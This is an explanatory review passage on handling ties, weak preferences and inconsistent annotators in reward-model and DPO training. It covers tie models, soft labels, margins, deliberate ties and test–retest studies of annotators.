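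RewardBench 2, a benchmark, tests this directly in its "Ties" category, which uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well in this category if it scores every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Among the models that Liu and colleagues compared, the experimental Skywork model that also trained on reversed pairs came first in the five other categories but fifth on ties, scoring 83.9 against the leader's 90.6.

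This is only weak evidence that discarding close pairs caused the lower score. The four models that scored higher than the main Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters, all have at least 70 billion. Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, scores on ties rise steeply with size, from 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9 at 8 billion. The main Skywork model also scored higher on ties than its predecessor of the same size (81.2 against 74.1). Developers who leave ties out of training could still keep some to test whether their reward model gives tied responses similar scores.

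## Training methods that use ties and weak preferences

A developer who wants to keep close pairs without arbitrarily choosing a winner needs a training loss that can represent ties or weak preferences. Some losses add a tie as a third possible outcome. Others replace the label with a number between 0 and 1, or encourage a larger reward gap when the annotator stated a stronger preference. Other methods estimate which pairs are tied, and some create ties on purpose.

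### Two classical models with a tie outcome

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. As Chen and colleagues recount, they reasoned that some judges cannot express a real preference when a difference is too small for them to perceive. In their model, an annotator's impressions fluctuate just as in Bradley–Terry, but the annotator names a winner only if one impression exceeds the other by more than a threshold, α. With Δ for the reward gap r_A − r_B,

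P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The usual way to write the model uses strengths λ = e^r and the parameter θ = e^α:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [ (λ_A + θλ_B)(λ_B + θλ_A) ]

Suppose Thorough and Brief both have a strength of 1, and θ is 2. Each wins with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and they tie with probability (4 − 1)/(3 × 3), also one third. If θ is 1, ties disappear and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The threshold resembles the one in Luce's semiorder, but it applies to fluctuating impressions, so a response that is better by several thresholds can still tie or lose.

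Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A winning rather than B should equal λ_A/λ_B. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it, and also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

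With ν at 1, equally strong responses again win, lose and tie a third of the time each. The models diverge as the gap grows:

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper (θ = 2): win / tie / loss | Davidson (ν = 1): win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1.10 | 60% / 26% / 14% | 52% / 30% / 17% |
| 2.20 | 82% / 13% / 5% | 69% / 23% / 8% |
| 4.39 | 98% / 2% / 1% | 89% / 10% / 1% |

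When the gap Δ between two responses' scores is large, the probability of a tie shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δ) under the Rao–Kupper model but only e^(−Δ/2) under the Davidson model. On Arena, ties became only slightly less common as the gap between two chatbots' ratings widened. This fits Davidson's slower decline better, although a chatbot's rating is a poor guide to the quality of any one response.

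The effect of discarding ties depends on which model describes the data. Under Davidson's model, a gap of 1.10 produces 3 wins for every loss, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the decided pairs recovers the correct gap. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the same gap produces 4.2 wins for every loss, and the same procedure overestimates the gap as 1.44.

### How a tie label changes the scores

Training on a label with a winner always raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Training on a tie pulls unequal scores together and has no effect on equal ones. For a score gap of Δ, the strength of this pull is σ(Δ + α) − σ(α − Δ) under Rao–Kupper and σ(Δ) − ½ under Christiano and colleagues' method, which counts a tie as half a vote for each response. The table compares the options for a tied pair when the reward model currently scores one response higher. In the forced-winner column,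 the higher-scoring response is also the recorded winner.

| Current gap | Forced winner | Half a vote each | Davidson (ν = 1) | Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | widens, 0.50 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1.10 | widens, 0.25 | narrows, 0.25 | narrows, 0.17 | narrows, 0.46 |
| 3.00 | widens, 0.05 | narrows, 0.45 | narrows, 0.37 | narrows, 0.89 |

Counting a tie as half a vote for each response is the limit of Davidson's tie loss as its tie parameter ν approaches zero. The Rao–Kupper loss pulls the scores of tied responses together about twice as hard as either of these methods, so it suits a dataset with reliable tie labels better than one in which annotators choose "tie" to avoid deciding.

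In DPO, the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward gap starts at zero. A dataset containing only ties would therefore leave the policy unchanged. Ties begin to affect training once other pairs have changed the policy.

### DPO with ties

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO by using the implicit reward gap for Δ. They set the parameters so that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which means θ = 3 for one model and, in the notation above, ν = 2 for the other. They then repeated the translation and summarization experiments in which tied pairs with forced winners had made ordinary DPO worse. For the translations, from Chinese and French into English, an automatic metric had identified the ties. No such metric was available for the summaries, so they first trained an ordinary DPO model on all the pairs and then, for each prompt, labelled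 the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap as a tie.

With either tie loss, the tied pairs did not cause this harm. The policies performed about as well as policies trained with plain DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model. At the same distance from the reference model, they performed better than the plain DPO policies.

The implicit rewards show how this happened. With β at 0.1, the average gap in implicit reward between the translations in a clear pair was 2.9 for the Rao–Kupper version and 8.2 for plain DPO trained without ties. On tied pairs, the standard deviation of the gap was 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version, about a quarter of that for plain DPO trained on the same data. The Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied pairs, 2.5 and 9.6 percentage points more than plain DPO.

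The classification test somewhat favours the new losses because it uses the same formula to distinguish wins from ties as they do in training. The translation experiments used the same metric to select the pairs and to grade the results. The conference version by Chen and colleagues also reports that the tie losses improved on DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO, with α set to 0.5. Most of their data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each response, and they counted two responses with identical scores as tied. In one of these pairs, both responses say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the standard version of the dataset records one as the winner.

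The training sets each contained 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, a Mistral model trained without any ties scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO. Both scores fell as the share of ties rose, reaching 6.24 for TODO and 6.14 for DPO at 30%. A Llama 3 model trained with TODO did best with 20% ties.

Part of TODO's advantage therefore comes from its loss on pairs with a winner, rather than from ties. That loss, −log σ(Δ − 0.5), keeps pushing the scores apart for longer than DPO's does. The Mistral scores also do not show that ties are useless, because each added tie replaced a clear pair in a set of fixed size.

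Guo and colleagues also tested TODO with ties that people had chosen when voting between chatbots on Arena. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. MT-Bench scores rose for both methods, from 5.52 to 5.83 for TODO and from 5.50 to 5.71 for DPO. These differences are small and come from one model, but they are the most relevant evidence for the method because the tie labels elsewhere came from a metric or another language model.

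### What happens to rewards when annotators break ties at random

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao–Kupper model to work out how forced choices distort a reward model. They assume that annotators who would have declared a tie flip a coin when they have to pick a winner. The choice probability then becomes P(A wins) + ½P(tie), and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices learns the gap

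Δ_learned = Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the gap. A true gap of 1.10 becomes 0.99 when θ is 2 and 0.65 when θ is 5. The gap never shrinks by more than log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

This result assumes that annotators flip a coin when the difference they perceive is below the threshold. If they instead follow their faint impression of which response is better, their forced choices match Bradley–Terry exactly and the gaps do not shrink.

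Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties for their experiments, which they name as the main limitation of their work. Instead, they asked two language models whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were equally good. Llama 3 labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. These counts differ so much that at least one model must be a poor substitute for a human annotator marking ties.

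They then trained policies on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, and language models judged the results. The tie loss did better against plain DPO as the share of ties rose, and it won clearly when all the pairs were ties. That last result is stronger evidence that picking a winner in tied pairs does harm than that policies can learn from ties. With only ties, the tie loss does not push a policy away from the reference model, so in effect a nearly untrained model beat one trained on arbitrary winners.

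The DPO studies also assume very different tie rates. Under Rao–Kupper, two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 24% for TODO's setting, 50% for Chen and colleagues' and 67% for the θ of 5 that Liu and colleagues used. None of the studies estimated this probability from people's behaviour. Guo and colleagues report that performance changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8, which corresponds to tie rates from 5% to 38%, so a rough estimate may be good enough for training, but a developer would need a better one to predict how often annotators will call a tie.

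### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the winner with a number *q* between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who preferred A. The loss is the cross-entropy between *q* and the predicted choice probability:

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

The first term has the derivative −q(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to Δ, and the second has (1 − q)σ(Δ). They add up to σ(Δ) − q. The loss therefore falls while the predicted probability is below *q*, rises once it is above, and reaches its minimum at

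σ(Δ) = q, or Δ = log[ q / (1 − q) ]

A soft label of 0.75 gives an optimal reward gap of 1.10, the same as a hundred hard labels split 75 to 25. A label of 0.9 gives 2.20, and a label of 0.5, which is equivalent to half a vote for each response, gives zero. The implicit reward gap in DPO has the same optimum. Because this optimum is finite, training no longer pushes the policy to drive the losing response's probability to zero, as it does when a single hard label makes a preference look certain.

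The hard part is choosing *q*. With ten annotators per pair, the share that preferred A is a reasonable estimate of the choice probability. With one annotator who answered "slightly better", a developer might set *q* to 0.6, but this treats the strength of a preference as a frequency, and the two can differ. Almost everyone would pick Thorough+ over Thorough, because it is the same text with one more useful line, but would call it only slightly better. *q* should then be close to 1 if it represents how often people prefer Thorough+, but close to 0.5 if it represents how strongly they prefer it.

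Developers can also use label smoothing, which applies the same *q* to every pair, such as 0.9 for the response the annotator chose. This limits how confident the model can become, but it treats close pairs and clear ones alike. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) included label smoothing among its baselines, with a reward model as the judge. Across three language models and seven sets of test prompts, label-smoothed DPO beat plain DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons.

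### Margins from stated strength

When annotators say how much better the preferred response is, developers can keep the hard label and use the stated strength in another part of the loss. There are two common ways to do so, where *m* is a number that grows with the stated strength:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

With the margin loss, the gradient stays above one half until the winner leads by *m*. The scaled loss gives strong preferences more weight, as if they appeared in the dataset several times. Meta used margins for the reward models behind Llama 2 and dropped them for Llama 3. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference project later found that the scaled loss worked better.

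The two losses affect the size of the rewards quite differently. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 30 found Thorough clearly better, 45 found Thorough slightly better, 20 found Brief slightly better, and 5 found Brief clearly better. Let *m* be 2 for a clear preference and 1 for a slight one.

| Loss | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 1.10 |
| Scaled | 1.25 |
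| Margin | 2.19 |

The scaled loss amounts to counting 105 votes against 30 instead of 75 against 25. The margin loss doubles the gap between the scores, so they no longer translate into choice probabilities, and a policy trained on them moves further from the reference model unless the developer raises β. Comparing the two losses at a single value of β therefore mixes the benefit of knowing preference strength with the effect of moving the policy further from the reference model.

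Chittepu and colleagues compared the scaled and margin losses within DPO, using 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences and the dataset's score differences as preference strengths. The model trained with the scaled loss was more accurate at identifying the higher-scoring of two responses (64.0% against 61.3%). But the model trained with the margin loss produced better responses, beating plain DPO 56.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the scaled loss. These results are compatible with Nvidia's finding, which concerned reward models.

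Strength ratings are hard to compare across people, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If Thorough beats Curt by more than it beats Brief, the current reward gap between Thorough and Brief, say 0.8, becomes the margin that Thorough must have over Curt. Training treats this 0.8 as fixed, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the preference for Thorough over Brief instead of widening Thorough's lead over Curt.

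GPT-4.1 supplied these judgments for randomly matched preferences from the same set of 5,000. Its judgments agreed with the ordering implied by the UltraFeedback scores 75% of the time. It labeled 7.9% of the comparisons as ties, which the researchers discarded. The resulting policy beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time. The judgments are demanding, since each one involves reading up to four responses and two prompts, and nobody has yet shown that people can make them reliably.

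A variant of the method compares every preference with two weaker ones, so that weak preferences appear much more often in training. When strengths came from the dataset's scores, this raised classification accuracy from 71% for plain DPO to 80%, mostly by getting more of the weak pairs right. Replacing the strength judgments with random ones did not lower accuracy, so the gain probably came from training on weak pairs more often rather than from information about their strength. The policy trained with score-based strengths still wrote worse responses than the policy trained on randomly matched preferences, so accuracy on close pairs is a poor guide to whether a training method improves a model's writing.

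### Margins when some prompts are noisier than others

A margin of 1 means little unless we know how noisy the judgments are. Annotators may be consistent about a coding question and erratic about a vague request for advice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale *s* that depends on the prompt:

loss = −log σ( (Δ − m) / s )

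A large scale *s* flattens the loss around the margin, so falling short of the margin matters less. An alternative version divides only the gap Δ by *s*, so a noisier prompt needs a larger gap to meet the same margin.

Estimating *s* is difficult when each prompt has only one pair, because any change in the scale can be offset by a change in the rewards. The researchers prove that, if the values inside σ were known, a prompt's margins would determine its scale only when no fixed scores for the responses have those margins as their differences. Suppose the margins are 1 for Thorough over Brief, 1 for Brief over Warm and 2 for Thorough over Warm. Scores of 2 for Thorough, 1 for Brief and 0 for Warm reproduce all three, so the scale stays undetermined. If the last margin were 1, no scores would work and the scale could be recovered.

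Most prompts have only one pair, so Khorasani and colleagues pool information across prompts. They split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They use each policy to compute reward gaps for the group it was not trained on. They then train a small network on these gaps and the stated strengths to predict *s* from the prompt, within a range of ½ to 2, and freeze it before training the final policy.

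They tested the method on Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, in which people stated how strong their preferences were. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart trained with plain DPO on 800 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. Length normalization divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens.

| | Same scale for all prompts | Learned scale |
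|---|---|---|
| Without length normalization | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| With length normalization | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale made a large difference only when combined with length normalization. This fits the researchers' finding that prompts whose responses vary more in length can receive a larger scale even if annotators are no less certain about them. Normalization removes this distortion, but the scale can still reflect other errors in the auxiliary policies, and the researchers do not claim that it measures annotators' noise. The main results come from a single training run per method. With a 1-billion-parameter model, margins on their own made almost no difference (50.6%).

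### Estimating which pairs are tied

Most datasets have neither tie labels nor strengths. PLC-DPO tries to infer from the policy itself whether a recorded label is right, reversed or uninformative. For each pair it does the following:

1. It computes the implicit reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, subtracts the recent average gap and divides by the recent standard deviation. The result is *z*.
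2. It turns *z* into three weights that add up to 1. A high *z* favours "clean", a low one favours "flip", and a value near zero favours "tie".
3. It mixes three losses according to these weights. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flip loss is DPO with the winner and loser swapped, and the tie loss pushes the gap towards zero.
4. It blends the mixture with ordinary DPO, relying on the mixture more when one weight dominates. Early in training it uses ordinary DPO alone.

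Cho and colleagues report that their method had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test set. The next best method reached 55.5%. When they replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had identical scores, their method's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 percentage points.

The tie state contributed little of this benefit on ordinary data. In a test with a small model, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels that the policy contradicts.

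To check whether the tie weight reflects human judgments, Cho and colleagues applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most of them judged the pair a tie. The order is right, but the differences are so small that the method would be very weak at detecting tied pairs. Even a weight of 0.1 leaves 90% of the mixture to the other two states.

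The first step may be part of the reason. It subtracts the average gap, so *z* is zero for a pair with an average gap, not for a pair with equal rewards. If the average gap and the standard deviation are both 2, a pair with equal rewards has a *z* of −1, which counts as evidence that the label is reversed. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the responses may be equally good or the policy may not have learned the difference yet. PLC-DPO's definition of a tie deliberately covers both cases.

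### Deliberate ties

Developers can create ties instead of having to find them. If winners in a dataset tend to contain more emojis, a model trained with DPO will learn to write emojis, whether or not they affected anyone's choice. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The emojis may predict the winner directly, or they may accompany a quality that people do care about, so that the model attributes part of that quality's effect to the emojis. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, since the new pairs contain the same pattern.

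An earlier paper from the same group introduced tie training as a remedy. The developer adds pairs that are equal in substance but differ in style, such as Thorough with and without emojis, and names each version the winner half the time. In these pairs, style correlates with neither the winner nor substance. The group proved that, under simplifying assumptions, adding these ties reduces the policy's reliance on style.

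The tie's effect depends on what the policy has already learned. For a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the tie loss is

gradient = (β / 2) × tanh(m / 2) × d

Here *m* is the implicit reward gap between the two versions, not a margin, and *d* is the difference in their style features. Training moves against the gradient, so it reduces the weight on whatever stylistic difference currently produces the gap. If the policy gives both versions the same reward, *m* is zero and the policy learns nothing from the tie.

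This suggests a way to choose ties when training on all of them would be expensive. The ideal choice would also account for how the rest of the training data resists each change, and Moya and colleagues derive a formula for that, but it requires the curvature of the loss and a way to measure reliance on style. If the style differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

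m × tanh(m / 2)

The rule is therefore to train an ordinary DPO model first, measure its reward gap on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. By this formula, a tie with a gap of 3 is worth about 22 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

In one experiment, a language model chose between hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, apart from a small random term, while details such as the building's age were only correlated with the better hotel. The test reversed that correlation. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen by the rule, and 74.6% of the time with 500 ties chosen at random. In a second experiment, safe responses usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with ties chosen by the rule and 59.3% with ties chosen at random.

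The rule identifies ties in the opposite way from PLC-DPO, which treats a pair as tied when its gap is unremarkable. If the policy already scores two responses equally, the only correction needed is to remove the forced winner. Ties are most useful for training when the policy has a strong and unwarranted preference for one response, but these ties cannot be identified from the policy's own rewards. They have to come from annotators who judged the responses equally good or from a developer who built them to be so.

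Building deliberate ties requires changing a response without affecting its quality. Deleting emojis probably qualifies. Shortening a response may remove something useful, and Fradkin and colleagues found that many users on Arena prefer longer responses. A deliberate tie between a longer and a shorter response would then override annotators' preferences. Moya and colleagues tested only features that they had planted or could fully control, and they leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

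### Testing for unwanted preferences

Most tests of reward models use pairs with a known winner, so they cannot reveal a strong preference between two equally good responses. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 can. Suppose two reward models give these scores to answers to its question about the colours of the rainbow:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Indigo | 3.8 | 1.2 |
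| Brown | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models score the correct answers above the wrong one, so both would have perfect pairwise accuracy. But the second model scores red 2.8 higher than indigo, which implies a 94% probability of choosing red over indigo, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to answer "red" almost every time. The first model does better in the Ties category because it gives the correct answers similar scores.

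Labels with a winner teach a reward model to score red above brown, but only tie labels, soft labels of 0.5 and deliberate ties directly teach it to score red and indigo alike. Guo and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues evaluated their methods on the original RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, so their results cannot show whether the methods make a model better at scoring red and indigo alike.

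## Annotators who contradict their own earlier answers

A tie label helps when annotators know that they can hardly choose between two responses. Other annotators pick one response without hesitation, then pick the other a few days later. Researchers can find these annotators by showing them the same pair twice.

### What a second answer reveals

**Test–retest agreement** is the share of repeated comparisons on which an annotator gives the same answer both times. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) calls this stability, following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability differs from reproducibility, which is agreement between annotators, and from accuracy, which is agreement with a known standard.

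If an annotator picks Thorough with probability *p*, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, then

test–retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Choice probability | Expected test–retest agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

Even a careful annotator will therefore look unreliable on close pairs. A developer who ranks annotators by test–retest agreement has to give them all equally difficult pairs, or the ranking will partly reflect who got more of the close ones.

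Disagreement between annotators can come from wavering or from differences in taste, and test–retest agreement can separate the two. Suppose one annotator picks Thorough 90% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time. They agree with each other 34% of the time, but with their own earlier answers 70% of the time on average. The gap of 36 percentage points is the square of the difference between their choice probabilities (0.6² = 0.36). If both had the same choice probability, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves.

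High test–retest agreement doesn't show that the judgments are good. An annotator who always clicks the longer response would score 100%.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Experimenters have asked people to repeat choices between gambles since the 1950s, and participants commonly change 15–30% of their answers. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024), Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn showed people the same 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session. The outcomes ranged from losing £1 to winning £5, and the researchers played out one choice for real money. The 155 participants who passed an attention check changed their answer in 19.3% of comparisons between two showings. In a 2001 experiment by John Hey with similar gambles, participants changed 10.2% of their answers between consecutive rounds.

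Choices were more consistent when the gambles differed more in average payout, as random utility models predict. Repeating the pairs in the same order did not affect consistency. People matched their earlier choices less often when the two showings were further apart, and more often with practice, so the noise in their choices was not simply independent and constant in size across showings.

Practice also didn't make people more likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payout. Instead, they increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. An annotator who becomes more consistent over a long project may similarly have settled on a shortcut, such as favouring bulleted lists.

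Someone who is indifferent may also change their answer, since they have no reason to choose the same way twice. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) recall a warning from 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference would make indifference "all-pervasive". To test the indifference explanation, they showed 308 people 15 sets of two to four lotteries, repeating each set five times. Participants could also avoid choosing, at a small expected cost.

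Indifference is a good explanation for a person alternating between lotteries A and B only if that person ranks A and B the same way against every other lottery. About a quarter of participants made all 75 decisions in line with a single ranking that could contain ties, and about half of them had at least one tie. Indifference alone could not explain all the choices of the other three quarters. Some of the inconsistency faded with practice. The share of people whose choices fitted a ranking without ties nearly doubled between the first round and the last, to 57.5%, even though nobody received feedback.

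### Repeated judgments of text

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found through a systematic review that language researchers rarely report test–retest agreement. In their own experiments, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to preference annotation, since participants compared two responses to a query of their own. Their 68% agreement breaks down as follows by the strength of the first answer:

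| First answer | Same response favoured again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Annotators chose a winner in all 75 first answers, so the retest cannot show whether ties are stable. The results count a change from a winner to "about the same" as a disagreement and do not separate it from a full reversal. This scoring favours strong preferences, because a one-step change from "much better" to "slightly better" still counts as agreement, while a one-step change from "slightly better" to "about the same" does not.

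The sample is also too small to establish a difference between slight and strong preferences. With 29 comparisons in one group and 46 in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because the answers came from only ten people. These results are weak support for the researchers' decision to train only on "much better" pairs.

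Some judgments of text are much more stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because two different annotators also met it in 78% of comparisons of overall similarity, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

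An annotator may also answer one question about a text more consistently than another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, between five weeks and ten months apart. The expert's self-agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions.

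The expert had designed the seven categories, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. The changes also followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions each time but often began them one step earlier or later. Because the study had only one reader, it shows that such patterns can occur but not how common they are.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

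In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave what looked like random answers. He concluded that they had no opinion but had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers **non-attitudes**. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference datasets also contain non-attitudes, and propose four categories of answers.

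Ghafouri and colleagues looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants talked with language models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same model's identical reply to the same message two scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points.

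| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no opinion | a friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | a judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | improve the question, interpret with caution |
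| Measurement artifact | a misunderstanding or inattention | a reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | a real view, which may not have settled yet | agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | use for training |

The percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that 57% of annotators' answers are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that, because of their selection, they cannot estimate how common each category is.

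The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This match between content and category follows largely from how they made the assignments, though the paper presents it as evidence for the taxonomy. As they note, a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores.

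### Whether the PRISM ratings changed over time

Kirk and colleagues had already examined repeated ratings without selecting for inconsistency. They also happened to find 44 cases in which a participant had scored identical replies to the same message. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, compared with an average of 35.4 when different people rated the same reply.

The repeats usually arose because two models gave identical replies to one message, so the participant saw both at once. These small differences therefore measure how precisely people use a slider, and they do not show that opinions are stable over time.

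The 44 inconsistent cases may have the same problem, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on different occasions. After the opening message of a PRISM conversation, each screen showed two replies from the same model, and these could be identical. One of the non-attitudes is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", scored 100 and 50. A participant is unlikely to have typed that sentence in two conversations and received the same long reply, so both scores probably came from one screen. Someone who scores two identical replies differently on one screen may be careless or may think the task requires a winner. If the slider started in the middle, a score of 50 could also mean that the participant never moved it.

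The greeting must have appeared on at least two screens, because no screen showed more than two replies from one model. Even so, "Hi there!" may deserve a lower score in the middle of a conversation than at the start.

The paper's estimates of the inconsistency rate are harder to use. It first counts 136 of 683 candidate pairs of ratings in PRISM as inconsistent, or 19.9%. A later check at the same similarity threshold counts 24,138 of 43,933, or 54.9%. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In most of the others, the participant had scored different replies to the same message, so the different scores may have been right.

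### What the PluriHarms ratings show

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

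The two reactor prompts may not mean the same thing. Annotators as a group rated the second one 15 points lower, so many may have read it as a milder request. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The same researcher judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four other pairs, but annotators reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of ratings.

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. It uses a different measure of inconsistency, calculated for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

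inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. However, the prompts within a theme should differ in harmfulness. Li and colleagues had a language model write variants of each request at eleven levels of harm, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, then selected mostly intermediate ones.

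Suppose two annotators rate the same five prompts about child safety. The first gives 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100, and the second gives 5, 30, 55, 80 and 100. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.13 and 1.28. The second annotator looks ten times as inconsistent, although both rank the prompts in the same order and neither has changed an answer. The second annotator's average is also 33 points lower.

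This could explain at least part of why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, but someone who distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones within a theme will tend to have both a higher ratio and a lower average. Because 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

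The 18.6% figure also seems to add the effect of removing inconsistent annotators to the effect of removing consistent ones. The researchers simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and treating ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of annotators flipped the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half flipped it for 11. Together that makes 28 prompts, which is close to 18.6%.

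Even 11.3% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many of the prompts are borderline by design, so keeping a random half of the annotators would probably flip the result for some of them too.

### Whether a richer noise model would be enough

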